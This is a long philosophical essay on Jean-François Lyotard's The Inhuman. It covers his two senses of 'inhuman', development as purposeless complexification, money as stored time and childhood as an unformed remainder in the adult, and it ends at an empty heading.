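# Jean-François Lyotard's two inhumans: the system of development and the inhumanity of childhood

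## The book, its quarrel with humanism, and the two meanings of "inhuman"

*The Inhuman* (1991) collects sixteen talks and essays on time, technology and art by Jean-François Lyotard, the French philosopher who brought the word "postmodern" into philosophical debate. The French original, *L'Inhumain: Causeries sur le temps*, came out in 1988. In the introduction, "About the Human", Lyotard distinguishes two meanings of "inhuman". One is a technical and economic system that grows more complex without any human purpose guiding it. The other is the speechless, unformed condition in which every person begins life. He calls this condition childhood and thinks it persists in the adult. He wants readers to resist the system, and he suspects that childhood is the only means of resistance they have left.

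Lyotard (1924–1998) came to this position from the revolutionary left. In 1950 he took a job teaching philosophy at a school in Constantine, in French Algeria, where he read Marx. In 1954 he joined Socialisme ou Barbarie, a small group of revolutionary socialists hostile to Stalinism and the French Communist Party. For more than a decade afterwards, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-François Lyotard*, he devoted all his writing to revolutionary politics, above all the war in Algeria. By 1966 he had left organised Marxism because he no longer believed that any single theory could describe a whole society. He still helped organise the student protests of 1968, then spent several years on a philosophy of desire, whose main work was *Libidinal Economy* (1974).

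Lyotard became famous with *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), a report on the state of knowledge written for the Council of Universities of the government of Quebec. In it he defined the postmodern as "incredulity towards metanarratives". A metanarrative is a large story, such as the emancipation of humanity or the gradual unification of all knowledge, that gives people a reason to value science and education. If nobody believes these stories any more, laboratories and universities need another justification. Lyotard called it performativity, the rule that knowledge is valued for the efficiency it adds, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the best ratio of output to input. Students who have absorbed this rule stop asking whether a piece of knowledge is true and ask what it is good for. Lyotard thought the rule was especially bad for research. A really new idea often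 has no visible use for years, and funders who go by expected efficiency tend to back whatever most experts already favour.

*The Postmodern Condition* applies this rule to knowledge. In *The Inhuman*, Lyotard describes a process that runs through every part of society. He had also become less enthusiastic about his own famous term, "postmodern". On page 5 he remarks that, judging by the results, people have used it badly rather than well.

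Lyotard gave the talks collected in the book between 1983 and 1987 to, among others, an art school in Berlin, a seminar at the Pompidou Centre in Paris, a conference on music and repetition in Lyon and a foundation in Munich. On page 2 he describes all the chapters as commissioned lectures, mostly for non-specialists, though a few actually began as exhibition catalogue texts or magazine articles. He also warns that they do not amount to a manifesto or a treatise. The warning applies to the introduction too, where he states large claims in a line or two, often without arguing for them.

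### Against the value of "man"

Lyotard opens by attacking humanism, by which he means any philosophy that treats the value of "man" as beyond question. His list of humanists on page 1 includes philosophers with opposing views. Karl-Otto Apel sought an ultimate foundation for ethics in the rules that anyone who argues has already accepted, while Richard Rorty thought liberal values needed no foundation. Lyotard lists Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls as "counterfactual" humanists, since both reason from imagined situations. Habermas imagines a discussion free of all coercion, and Rawls imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society. John Searle is listed as a pragmatic humanist and Donald Davidson as a psychological one. The list ends with the French "neo-humanists", whom Lyotard does not name.

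Lyotard grants that these positions often contradict one another, but he objects that they all treat man, at least, as a certain value whose authority rules out further questions. This is thin criticism of the individual philosophers, since he gives each one an adjective and quotes none of them. Rorty, for example, could answer that he never put man beyond question and only doubted that anyone could settle the question from a neutral standpoint.

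Lyotard makes a better case with two examples that he describes at slightly more length. The first is the "return to Kant" among his contemporaries. Kant's analysis of the sublime concerns the mixed pleasure and pain of a mind faced with something too great for it to picture, and Lyotard finds in it a human subject that loses its unity. He says the new Kantians leave out this part of Kant and keep the part that reassures them. The second example is Hans Robert Jauss, a German theorist of how readers receive literature, who rejected Theodor Adorno's *Aesthetic Theory*, a notoriously tortuous book, as unreadable. Lyotard takes this verdict as a symptom of the humanist demand that writers and artists be communicable and speak of humans in a human way, which rules out in advance any work that might put the human in doubt.

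In *Wild Normativity*, a dissertation on Lyotard's ethics, McLennan (2011) reads the introduction as a polemic against Habermas and against "humanist blackmail", McLennan's term for the suggestion that anyone who wants to resist the damage done by modern technology must, to be consistent, accept some form of humanism. Lyotard names Habermas only once, alongside Rawls. But on page 5 he returns to "counterfactual" thinkers and faults them for drawing up ideal societies as though nothing more stood in the way of achieving them now than two centuries ago. The text therefore supports McLennan's reading, although Lyotard was attacking a wider group than the reading suggests.

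After the passage on Jauss, Lyotard uses two quotations to show that artists had long used "inhuman" as a word of praise. In 1913 the poet Guillaume Apollinaire wrote that artists are above all "men who want to become inhuman". In 1969 Adorno wrote that art stays loyal to humankind only by being inhuman towards it. Lyotard calls Apollinaire's remark ingenuous and Adorno's more prudent. Adorno's is more useful to him because it ties the inhumanity to a loyalty. On this view, an artist who gives people only what they already recognise as human lets them down. The quotations establish that someone can reject the humanist's idea of man for the sake of human beings, and the rest of Lyotard's argument depends on that possibility. Two sentences written 56 years apart cannot prove much about the avant-garde as a whole.

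### Two suspicions

On page 2 Lyotard states what he calls a simple but double suspicion: that something may be forcing human beings, in the humanists' sense, to become inhuman, and that what is proper to humankind may be to have something inhuman living inside it.

Lyotard's first claim is that the system is forcing people to become inhuman, a historical process that he thinks has recently entered a new phase. If he is right, "man" is a weak basis for opposing the system, because the system is remaking people to suit itself. His second claim is that people carry something inhuman within them from the start. This would be as true of people in antiquity as of people in 1988, and it would mean that "man" was never the settled value humanists took it for.

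Lyotard calls the inner inhuman *enfance*, which the English translators, Geoffrey Bennington and Rachel Bowlby, render as "childhood". Harvey (2020), in *Jean-François Lyotard, l'infantia et « l'humanité superflue »*, objects that the English word has helped readers to misunderstand him. Lyotard means less an age of life than the state of the *infans*, Latin for one who does not speak. Harvey remarks with some irony that childhood in this sense is inhuman by definition. The remark is reasonable, because Aristotle had already used articulate speech to divide humans from animals.

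The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the two meanings as the dehumanising effects of science and technology, and the potentially positive forces that the idea of the human represses. "Effects" is a little mild, because Lyotard attributes the inhumanity to the system itself, which would be just as indifferent to people while making them richer.

Lyotard calls it indispensable to keep the two inhumans apart, because the system makes people forget whatever escapes it, and childhood is what escapes it. He compares childhood to a familiar but unknown guest who torments the mind and makes it delirious, but also makes it think. The torment gets worse if the mind shuts this guest out or gives it no outlet. A person who confuses the two inhumans may, out of hatred for the system, try to expel the guest too in the name of a fully human life, and so lose what makes people think. Or they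 may value the guest and welcome the system as its ally.

As McLennan points out, the openness of childhood is also useful to the system, much as flexibility tends to help an organism whose environment keeps changing. An unformed being can become whatever the system needs next. Lyotard can still insist that the two inhumans are different, but he cannot assume that they always oppose each other.

### The mistake he admits to

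Lyotard writes on page 2 that it is a mistake to believe, "as happened to me", that the system's inhumanity can take over from the secret one and give it expression. He does not say when he believed this or where he wrote it.

The most likely answer is *Libidinal Economy*, though this is inferred from how well the book fits the description. In it Lyotard treats society as a circulation of desire. Intense feelings and impulses flow through institutions, which tame them and put them to use, and any institution may break down when the flow grows too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018) reports that he called capitalism a liberating form of this economy because it overthrows all kinds of institutions and traditional values in the pursuit of more money. In his later terms, the system was playing the role of the inner inhuman. The dates also fit, since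 Lyotard called *Libidinal Economy* "my evil book" in *Peregrinations*, which appeared in 1988, the same year as *L'Inhumain*.

But Crome (2022), in *Lyotard's Libidinal Economy*, describes a book more divided about capitalism than the confession suggests. In Crome's account, capital stirs up intense desires but also drains them by putting a price on them and making them exchangeable. Crome adds that Lyotard sometimes presented his later work as a correction of this book, but Crome prefers to see a series of fresh attempts at one problem, nihilism. *The Postmodern Condition* is a possible second candidate, because there Lyotard had looked to scientific research, which is surely part of the system, for the unexpected moves that break established rules.

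Whichever book he meant, others still hold the belief he gave up. Crome notes that *Libidinal Economy* has become a key text for accelerationists, political theorists who hold that the only radical response to capitalism is to speed up its uprooting of everything fixed. By 1988 Lyotard thought this hope rested on confusing the two inhumans. A system can break up an old institution without freeing what it held down, because the system can replace it with a more flexible form of control.

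### Saving time and losing it

The subtitle of the English edition is *Reflections on Time*, and Lyotard explains on pages 2 and 3 that time separates the two inhumans. Development, his usual name for the process by which the system grows, requires people to save time. He argues that going fast means forgetting fast, and his example is rapid reading, a technique that involves keeping the information that will be useful afterwards and forgetting the rest.

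He contrasts this with a slow kind of reading and writing that moves backwards, towards an unknown thing "within". He calls it anamnesis, from the Greek for recollection. Unlike looking up a recorded fact, anamnesis is work towards something that nobody ever clearly knew, so the person doing it cannot say beforehand what would count as finding it. "One loses one's time seeking time lost", Lyotard writes, alluding to Marcel Proust. Gaillard (2019), in *Recherche II*, takes up the link with Proust and finds that the artist's search is a loop, because the unconscious feeling that starts it is also its theme and its destination.

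Lyotard first calls anamnesis the opposite pole to acceleration, then takes this back because the two have "no common axis". If they lay on one scale, people could strike a balance between them by working more slowly. But someone who reads a report at half speed is still reading for information and is no closer to anamnesis.

Modern societies store more than any earlier culture could, so one could object that they forget very little. Lyotard would have to reply that they store only what has already taken the form of information, and that even a larger archive could not hold what never had a form.

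*Errant Affect, Inhuman Time(s)*, a research project at ICI Berlin that ran from 2016 to 2018, describes the contrast as one between a "not-yet-human" time of feeling and "post-human" demands to gain time. These labels are useful as long as readers don't take "not yet" to mean a stage that people outgrow.

### "Anything goes"

Lyotard reports the humanists' reply on page 1. They say that questioning what man is and what value is leads to "anything goes", and then everything becomes worthless. Their examples of thinkers who went past the limit are Nietzsche, whom fascist myth-makers captured, and Heidegger, who became a Nazi.

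Luc Ferry and Alain Renaut, two French philosophers who are probably among the unnamed neo-humanists, made the case at length in a book on the French philosophy of the 1960s. They attacked the idea, common among thinkers of Lyotard's generation, that humanism had contributed to modern oppression. They asked who could believe that Stalin launched his purges because he was still too humanist, or that Heidegger joined the Nazi party because he had not yet dismantled humanism thoroughly enough. McLennan, who sets out their argument, thinks it comes close to attacking a straw man. A fairer version of the claim would be that humanism was one necessary condition of such disasters, but not sufficient to cause them. He concedes that even this version is counterintuitive and that its defenders seldom argued for it rigorously.

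Humanists assume that reason has the task of giving form to whatever is still indeterminate, and that it cannot fail. Lyotard answers on page 4 that reason reasons only if it doubts this. If so, a philosopher who forbids questions about man to protect reason has already given up what made it reason. The distinction between the two inhumans provides a further answer. Someone who stops treating man as a fixed value is still bound by the debt each person owes to the childhood they came from, and Lyotard says on page 7 that remembering this debt may help people not to be unjust.

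Lyotard's argument about doubt is a good defence of questioning humanism, but it leaves open what ethics remains afterwards. He says nothing about Nietzsche and Heidegger beyond repeating the charge in a mocking voice. The harder problem, as McLennan points out, is that ethics seems to need someone who acts and someone to whom justice is due. A philosopher who has given up the universal human subject must say who these are and on what grounds anyone owes anything. A debt to childhood, which the introduction covers in a few lines, might be the beginning of an answer.

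The dispute continues. Lovasz (2025), in *Jean-François Lyotard's Anti-Humanist Agonistics*, quotes the sociologist Daniel Chernilo, who finds something self-defeating in a movement that can only list what humans are not. Lovasz replies that Lyotard does offer something positive, a theory of society as a set of processes that organise themselves without human direction, and that Lyotard affirms the inhuman nature of these processes. Lovasz works mainly from *The Differend* (1983), Lyotard's book on conflicts that no shared rule can settle. The description may suit that book, but in *The Inhuman* self-organising growth without human direction is the inhumanity that Lyotard wants people to resist.

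## How development grows without a purpose

Lyotard describes this growth in terms borrowed from physics. On page 5 he calls it complexification, negative entropy or, "more simply, development", as though the terms were interchangeable.

Entropy is a measure of disorder. A cup of hot coffee in a cool room loses its heat because there are vastly more ways for the heat to spread through the room than to stay in the cup. The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of a system cut off from its surroundings never falls. A system that draws energy from outside can still become more ordered, provided it creates at least as much disorder elsewhere. A plant does this with sunlight and a refrigerator with electricity. This local gain in order is called negative entropy, or negentropy. In *The End of Time*, Woodward (2012) links it to growth, explaining that a more complex system can use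 more outside energy and so preserve itself for longer. He quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who pictured people "swimming upstream against a great torrent of disorganization".

Order and complexity are different, though. Water loses entropy when it freezes, but an ice cube isn't complex in Lyotard's sense, which requires more and more parts and more links to regulate them. Lyotard needs a further principle to explain growth in complexity.

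### The third term

Lyotard claims on page 6 that, between any two elements already in relation, it is always possible to introduce a third term that will regulate the relation better, meaning more reliably and with greater capacity. His examples include trading partners, the cells of an organ, the constituents of a molecule, money and opposing armies, but he works through none of them.

Money is the easiest example to work through. Suppose people barter 100 kinds of goods. They need an exchange ratio for every pair, or 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 ratios. With money they need only 100 prices, and they can find any ratio by dividing one price by another. If a goat costs 40 coins and a loaf costs 2, a goat is worth 20 loaves. A baker who wants a goat also no longer has to find a goat owner who wants bread. Custom might once have fixed the rate at 20 loaves to a goat, but that is now one of many possible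 rates, since either price can change.

Money can then acquire intermediaries of its own. With coins alone, people can buy only what they can pay for today. Credit lets them spend next year's income, and the interest rate regulates how many of them do so. Credit agencies and insurers then come between borrower and lender. Lyotard claims that, in general, the more layers the middle term has, the more flexible and permissive the relation becomes. This is why he thinks the system can constrain people while appearing to allow them more and more. A borrower has more choices than someone who barters, but has to make them through institutions that the borrower doesn't control.

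The principle is persuasive as a description of what has often happened, but it is too strong as a law, and Lyotard gives no argument for the word "always". Every intermediary requires resources and can fail in new ways. A promise to deliver a goat later, for example, carries a risk of default that handing it over immediately avoids. Even when a better arrangement is possible, people may not adopt it, so there must also be some process that keeps the useful intermediaries and discards the others.

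### Growth, risk and the rights of man

Lyotard has a partial answer to the problem of failure. On page 7 he writes that development absorbs risks, stores the information they reveal and uses it as a new means of regulation. When many borrowers default, for example, lenders learn which kinds of borrower to avoid and turn the record into a credit score. A crisis can therefore leave the system with more parts than before. This works for failures that are frequent and survivable, as house fires are for an insurer, but not for a disaster that destroys the insurer and its records.

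Development needs no goal because each new arrangement creates relations that a further one can regulate. On page 7, Lyotard contrasts it with the emancipation of reason and human freedom. Emancipation could succeed or fail, but development has nothing to complete and only extends itself and speeds up. Lyotard had long held part of this view. *The Inhuman Condition*, an article on his 1985 exhibition *Les Immatériaux*, quotes his early essay "Dead Letter", which describes "a technologism that seeks its reason in itself alone".

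Lyotard draws a harsh conclusion about human rights. He says they came from "a quite different horizon" and can only be an episode within the system, though politicians can still invoke them to strengthen its authority. A common defence of free speech, that open societies innovate faster, illustrates his point. Anyone who relies on this defence makes the right depend on its results, and would have no reply if a censored society began to innovate faster. There may be better defences of rights, but they don't count under the rule of performativity, where efficiency is the only accepted reason.

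Lyotard adds that human interests in general come second to the survival of complexity. Woodward points out the political danger. If overall performance is what matters, eliminating the parts that perform badly looks like an improvement, and Lyotard suggests that these parts might include whole poor countries.

### The death of the sun

Development has no purpose, but Lyotard says it has a limit, which is the lifetime of the sun. He calls the sun's "anticipated explosion" the only challenge objectively posed to development. The sun is in fact too small to explode. According to the University of Warwick, only stars at least ten times its size do so, and in about five billion years the sun will run out of fuel and swell into a red giant. This does little harm to Lyotard's argument, which depends only on there being a time after which nothing can live on Earth. He discusses the same prospect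 in the book's first chapter, a dialogue on whether thought can go on without a body.

The more serious difficulty is Lyotard's claim that all research in the developed countries is already being organised to "take up this challenge", because a process without a goal can't take up a challenge in the ordinary sense. He may be relying on selection, since he writes in the same passage that the natural selection of systems is now cosmic rather than biological. Selection can produce what looks like purpose. For example, penicillin kills the bacteria that can't resist it and the survivors multiply, so the population becomes resistant without aiming to.

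But this works because the drug has already killed many bacteria. The sun has not died yet, and it will die only once for everything on Earth. Selection cannot have favoured a system for surviving an event that hasn't happened. So if researchers are preparing to leave the solar system, they are doing it on purpose, and development gets its goal from them. If they aren't, then companies, states and laboratories are competing over more immediate things, and some of what they build may one day be useful for leaving. Lyotard needs only the second possibility to argue that development grows without a purpose. But he would have to give up the claim that all research is already aimed at surviving the sun's death, for which he offers no evidence.

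Competition doesn't guarantee complexity either. Woodward reports that the philosopher Keith Ansell Pearson objects that evolution does not select for complexity, and that simple organisms survive much better than complex ones in some environments. Ansell Pearson also cites Ilya Prigogine and Isabelle Stengers, who showed that processes which increase entropy can help to create order, so entropy and order are less opposed than the picture of a struggle suggests. Economies may differ from organisms because people can record a successful method and deliberately build on it. If so, Lyotard would be describing a feature of human institutions, and his appeal to the cosmos would add little.

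### Leibniz's monad and stored time

The fifth chapter, "Time Today", describes the same process in terms of memory. Lyotard borrows from the seventeenth-century philosopher Leibniz, who held that the world consists of monads, simple mind-like units that each represent the whole universe with more or less clarity. God is at one extreme and retains all information, including what other minds call the future. What Leibniz calls a material point is at the other extreme, passing on each impulse as it arrives and keeping nothing. Human minds are somewhere in between.

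A being with more memory can compare an incoming event with more stored data before it reacts. Memory is the third term here, between the event and the response. Lyotard concludes on page 65 that the more complete a monad is, the more it neutralises events, and that nothing new can happen for a perfect one. He thinks the worldwide network of computers is becoming a more complete monad than humanity has ever been, with a memory that belongs to nobody.

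Lyotard's account of money follows from this. If one person hands over goods today for payment next month, the trade goes ahead only because both treat the payment as certain. The longer the interval, the greater the chance of something unexpected, and lenders calculate this risk and charge for it. Money is therefore "time stocked in view of forestalling what comes about" (page 66). People with money in reserve can act on the future before it arrives, and investing capital in research does this on the largest scale.

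Lyotard then asks why everyone has to save time and money when the results don't always benefit humanity, or even the people who are supposed to gain. He answers that the saving serves the expanding monad. He calls capital "the effect, observable on the earth, of a cosmic process of complexification" (page 67), a process that pulls the human race forward and that people have no power to master (page 64). He also suggests that the desire for profit is the same process at work in the nerve centres of the brain (page 71).

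This last suggestion explains too much, because if greed is negentropy at work in the brain, generosity or the wish to resist development could be too, and no observation would count against it. The account of money is much better, because it describes what lenders and insurers do and would hold even with no cosmic process behind it. Lyotard's remark on page 65 that technical systems seem to be "drawn by" an ideal of complete knowledge is also in tension with the introduction, since such an ideal sounds like a goal. He could answer that complete knowledge is only the direction of the trend, as a stone falls toward the ground without wanting to reach it.

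### The process as a story

Lyotard later turned this material into a short tale, "A Postmodern Fable", published in French in 1993. In Woodward's summary, living cells form and reproduce, first by division and then by sex, until an improbable animal stands upright. Language allows this animal to examine and improve its own methods. Farming and industry give it new sources of energy, and liberal democracies outlast more rigid societies because their openness lets them use energy better. Finally, the most complex system on Earth prepares to leave before the sun dies. Lyotard does not say what the human being and its brain, "or rather the Brain and its Human", would look like by then.

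Lyotard knew that the fable sounds like the kind of grand narrative he had declared unbelievable in 1979. He replies that its hero is energy, which is not a subject and has no lost home to regain, and that its ending offers people nothing to hope for. Ansell Pearson still accused him of giving capital a purpose and a life of its own. Woodward thinks Ansell Pearson took the fable too literally. In the book it appears under the heading "system fantasy", and an earlier version begins "The system said". The fable has no moral, but *The Fading of the Postmodern* points out that its last sentence, which asks readers to reflect on the story rather than believe it, could almost serve as one.

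Others have told similar stories in earnest. Woodward cites the architectural theorist Charles Jencks, who offered the growth of cosmic complexity as a new story to guide civilisation, and the Extropians, transhumanists who named their movement after the opposite of entropy. These examples lend some support to Lyotard's claim on page 5 that the technologists' "accredited philosophers" justify development by appeal to physics. He also says there that politicians justify their choices with the same discourse, which is harder to accept, because a minister can talk about competitiveness without having any view about entropy.

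### A hypothesis he does not accept

Lyotard says on page 6 that he is not adopting the hypothesis about development, and on page 69 he calls its Leibnizian version "foreign" to his way of thinking. He objects that it is metaphysics, a theory of everything that no evidence could verify. He argues that philosophers can no longer defend such theories, but that this one has gained authority in practice because people act on it. He calls development "the ideology of the present time", using "ideology" to mean less a set of ideas than a power to make ideas real.

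Lyotard's disclaimer is less clear-cut than it seems. On page 5 he says in his own voice that the system has recently undergone a profound transformation. On pages 6 and 7 he draws conclusions from the hypothesis he has just refused, including that the system does not come from human reason. The remark about profit and the brain comes two pages after he calls the hypothesis foreign, in a list of theses meant to show how foreign it is.

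According to Woodward, Lyotard's strategy was to describe the enemy at its strongest, so that any resistance he could find would hold even in the worst case. This is a sensible way to argue that people could resist even if the hypothesis were true. But it can't establish that resistance is all they have left, which would require the hypothesis to be true, or at least true enough to rule out the alternatives.

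### Can people steer it?

How much room people have to act depends on the sense in which the system is autonomous. In *Jean-François Lyotard and Postmodern Technoscience*, Simons (2022) takes Lyotard's cosmic language seriously. He objects to commentators who read *The Inhuman* as a critique of capitalism, including James Williams and Peter Gratton, whose entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the system's inhumanity with contemporary capitalism. Simons thinks they reverse cause and effect. On his reading, capitalism is only the latest form of a drive towards efficiency and complexity that runs through the whole history of the universe and rests on probability rather than anyone's intention.

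If so, abolishing capitalism would not stop development, and a ban on a technology would be one more regulation inside it. People might affect its speed or route. But Simons also says that the grand narratives held the drive in check until people stopped believing them. If stories about emancipation could restrain a cosmic tendency, laws and institutions might restrain it too. The appeal to probability also needs care, since the second law makes disorder the probable outcome, and Lyotard himself calls human complexity "extremely improbable".

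The other reading starts from Lyotard's remarks on ideology. Suppose a minister believes that technological growth is unstoppable and that any country which regulates it will fall behind. The minister declines to regulate, and ministers elsewhere do the same for the same reason. Each now faces real pressure from the others, so their shared belief has helped to make itself true. On this reading, development is autonomous only in the sense that nobody in particular decides on it. People could steer it, but countries would have to act together, because one that acted alone would fall behind. Gratton's entry is closer to this reading, because it says that capitalism works through "the ideology of 'development'".

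The text supports Simons on one point, that capitalism is an effect of something older. In thesis 2 of "Time Today", after the disclaimer, Lyotard denies that capital is an economic and social phenomenon and calls it "the shadow cast by the principle of reason on human relations". But the principle of reason, the demand that every event have a cause someone can determine, is a way of thinking, and Lyotard says on page 74 that non-Western traditions question things quite differently. The cosmic sentence Simons quotes from page 67 belongs to the hypothesis Lyotard disowns two pages later. The ideological reading therefore fits the book better, although Lyotard never drew the hopeful conclusion it allows.

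### The fable applied to AI

*Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, which cites work from as late as January 2025, deliberately reads the fable more literally than Lyotard intended. It treats today's AI research as the fable's preparation for leaving Earth. It relies mainly on the scientist James Lovelock, who expected AI to give rise to a new form of "electronic life". Humans would have prepared the way for this life, as the first photosynthesising organisms did for animals. Lovelock saw an early sign of it in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because the program taught itself and surpassed people.

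AlphaGo is weaker evidence than this suggests. The version that beat Lee had first learned from records of human games, and only its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began from the rules alone. In both cases engineers chose the game and made winning the goal. Lovelock's example of chip manufacturing suits Lyotard's principle better. The wiring in modern chips is so fine that people need computers to manufacture it, so computers have become the middle term in making computers. But companies still decide which chips to build.

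The article also discusses the philosopher Yuk Hui, who wants many different technical systems to exist side by side so that no single one can absorb everything. That would be a way to steer development, but the article then turns to the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that the universe is itself a mathematical structure, in which a human being is one elaborate pattern among others. It ends by finding in the fable an "inevitable disinheritance of the Human". Lyotard's fable describes preparations for a departure and leaves open what, if anything, would survive it. The article finds inevitability there because it treats the fable as fact, though Lyotard asked readers only to reflect on it.

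## What childhood leaves in the adult

Lyotard draws on education to argue that childhood escapes development, even if development turns its own failures into means of regulation. He makes the argument in about two pages of the introduction.

### The argument from education

On page 3 Lyotard compares children with kittens. Kittens become cats within a few hours of birth, but children need years of education before they can take part in adult life. He infers that nature does not completely programme human beings. If it did, education would be both unnecessary and impossible, because there would be nothing left to form. Language, family and school make up for this initial lack by giving the child what he calls a second nature.

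Cats do not need schooling to become cats, though kittens are a slightly unfair example, since they are born blind and learn some of their hunting from their mothers. A large difference of degree between cats and humans is enough for this step of the argument.

Lyotard then asks whether education uses up the lack entirely. If it did, adults would fit their institutions as easily as cats live as cats. Instead they struggle all their lives to conform to institutions, which they criticise, find painful and feel tempted to escape. Lyotard sees the same restlessness in literature, the arts and philosophy, which are themselves institutions, as well as in troubled individuals. He concludes that traces of the child's indetermination persist in the adult.

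The first half of this argument is valid. If a complete education would produce adults who fit, and adults don't fit, then their education wasn't complete. But an incomplete education could leave many things behind. Lyotard says the adult's struggle would be "inexplicable" without a remainder of childhood, so one good rival explanation is enough to show he has overstated his case.

An adult's struggle with institutions, or criticism of them, can have several explanations besides the childhood that Lyotard thinks persists in adults. A girl whose family teaches her to obey her elders, and whose school teaches her to question them, will struggle as an adult even if she learns both lessons perfectly. A tenant may criticise a housing law simply because it favours landlords. Lauret (2008), in *Une inquietude a l'egard de l'institution des enfants*, supplies two more explanations, although he is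 sympathetic to Lyotard and doesn't use them against him. The first is Kant's view that education is bound to be imperfect, because the first teachers had no teachers themselves and each generation passes on its faults. The second is that liberal societies teach people to question tradition on principle, so an adult who criticises the school may have learned exactly what it taught.

What resists education could also be something definite. A trained dog still pulls on the lead when it smells a rabbit, but that doesn't mean the dog is unformed. Human appetites could likewise explain the temptation to escape institutions.

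Lyotard could answer that a person caught between two rules needs some distance from both to invent a third. This answer helps only a little, since people often make new rules by combining old ones. Art is his best evidence, especially when artists don't know beforehand what they are trying to make. Bell, in *Jean-Francois Lyotard, 'Readings in Infancy'*, quotes his later remark, about the poet Paul Valéry, that forming a form "is not bound to a project". A poet's interests and training don't settle which line a poem still needs, though training and luck may explain most of the choice. The argument therefore shows that no education is complete. A remainder of childhood is one possible explanation for what education doesn't determine, and it is more plausible for poems than for disputes about rent.

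### Two claims to the name "human"

Lyotard concludes that people can take pride in being human for opposite reasons. The child cannot speak, stand upright or calculate its own advantage, yet Lyotard calls it "eminently the human" because its distress "heralds and promises things possible" (p. 4). Its helplessness also makes adults' own lack of humanity apparent, and is a call to them to become more human. The adult's claim to be human rests instead on knowledge, will and a share in the values of civilisation.

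The word "inhuman" can also apply both to education and to what disturbs institutions. Lyotard writes that all education is inhuman because it involves constraint and terror. He means what Freud called castration, the threat under which a child gives up its first desires, rather than cruelty by teachers, and he cites Freud's remark that however parents bring up a child, they will do it badly. Anything that brings distress and indetermination back into an institution also looks inhuman to reasonable people, and Lyotard says they are right to fear it. Lauret thinks this is realistic, and suggests that any parent or teacher has wavered between despair at a child's resistance and fear of becoming a tyrant.

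This complicates the distinction between the two inhumans, because adults constrained children long before the modern system existed. Lyotard connects the two on page 6, where he says the system now forces the child's indetermination into shape, even when it looks permissive. Someone can therefore object to the system without objecting to education. As Lauret stresses, Lyotard accepts education as necessary and legitimate, and he isn't nostalgic for childhood.

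Lyotard rejects one way humanists could reconcile the two claims, which is to treat the child as a promise and the adult as its fulfilment, in a dialectic like Hegel's, where each stage overcomes the last but also preserves it. He sees that this would reduce the conflict to a difference of emphasis. "I do not like this haste", he writes on page 4. This reconciliation treats whatever is unformed as destined to become part of a system, and so gets rid of anything that can't be harmonised. Lauret remarks that, on this humanist view, the truest loyalty to childhood would be to abolish it. Lauret thinks that Lyotard keeps the dialectic but, like Adorno, refuses to let it reach a final settlement.

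A follower of Hegel could answer that nothing important is lost, because an adult who remembers being afraid of the dark, and can therefore comfort a frightened child, has preserved something of childhood. Lyotard would have to say that the adult has preserved only what turned out to be useful. But he would be assuming that there was something more to preserve, so his reply is no stronger than the argument from education.

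### The hostage and the debt

Lyotard calls the child a hostage of the adults who raise it (p. 4) and the soul a hostage of the secret inhuman, its "unknown guest" (p. 2). A person is first in the power of adults and later, as an adult, in the power of the child's condition, without having agreed to either. Lyotard may have had in mind Emmanuel Levinas, who used "hostage" to describe a responsibility that binds people before they choose it. Locke, in *Lyotard's Infancy*, counts Levinas among the influences on this part of Lyotard's work.

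The debt to childhood is equally involuntary. It has no creditor or sum, nor the repayment date that ordinary debts usually have. On page 7 Lyotard says that each soul owes it to the indetermination from which it was born "and does not cease to be born". The last phrase suggests that nobody can repay the debt because people keep borrowing from the same indetermination whenever they begin something they don't yet know how to do. To settle the debt would be to treat childhood as finished, which is what Lyotard means by forgetting it.

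Lyotard does not explain why coming from something should create a debt to it. Everyone also comes from a single cell, and nobody feels indebted to that. The nearest thing to a reason is the child's call on page 4. Adults can speak and reason because other people responded when they were helpless as children. But this would more naturally support a debt to those people than to a condition. Harvey, by contrast, suspects that Lyotard has kept a Judeo-Christian morality in which people are guilty of what they were before they could speak.

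Lyotard also takes from Freud the view that what people shut out of their minds comes back and troubles them more. His remark on page 2 that "discontent grows with this civilization" alludes to Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents*. But in repression as Freud usually describes it, a person pushes away an idea or a wish they have had. Lyotard's guest never took the form of an idea, so no analyst could help a patient recover it as a memory.

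### *Readings in Infancy*

Lyotard developed the idea in *Lectures d'enfance* (1991), six essays on Joyce, Kafka, Arendt, Sartre, Valéry and Freud. The complete English translation, *Readings in Infancy*, appeared in 2023. Bamford notes in *Afterword* that the book fits closely with *The Inhuman*, and quotes the book's first sentence, "Nobody knows how to write." In the preface Lyotard calls his subject by the Latin name *infantia* and defines it as what does not speak itself. He says that it is not an age of life and does not pass. Each of the six writers has another name for it, such as birth for Arendt, disorder for Valéry and the infantile for Freud.

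In *The Inhuman*, childhood comes first, and education fails to absorb all of it. The preface, which Harvey quotes at length, changes this account. There, people who speak keep setting infancy aside, and by doing so they turn it into something lost and shelter it without knowing. Infancy in this sense depends on speech, as a pause in music depends on the notes played around it. This makes it much easier to explain why infancy persists, because adults create the remainder afresh every time they speak, but it also makes it less clear that the remainder is anything they had as babies.

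The essay on Kafka returns to the terror of education. In Kafka's story "In the Penal Colony", an officer shows a visitor a machine designed to kill condemned men by cutting their sentences into their skin. The condemned man doesn't know his sentence and has had no chance to defend himself. As Locke explains, Lyotard reads this as showing how any law treats a body that was alive before the law reached it. For Lyotard, the body's innocence is its crime, because it knew nothing of good and evil. Locke extends the point to language and education, and adds that some such violence is inevitable. But the comparison overlooks that a child who learns to write gains an ability and lives to use it, while Kafka's machine is meant to kill.

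Lyotard returns to the guest, the hostage and the debt in his essay on Arendt. Bell quotes his description of a soul "inhabited by something to which no answer is ever given". Lyotard calls this "Antigone's infancy", after the heroine of Sophocles who buries her brother against the king's orders. The debt is now one of "being there in spite of everything", and adults who lose all respect for it merely survive. This is closer to wonder at being alive than to anything people owe to their upbringing. It avoids the problem of saying to whom the debt is owed, but it is also further from the comparison with kittens.

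### The affect-phrase

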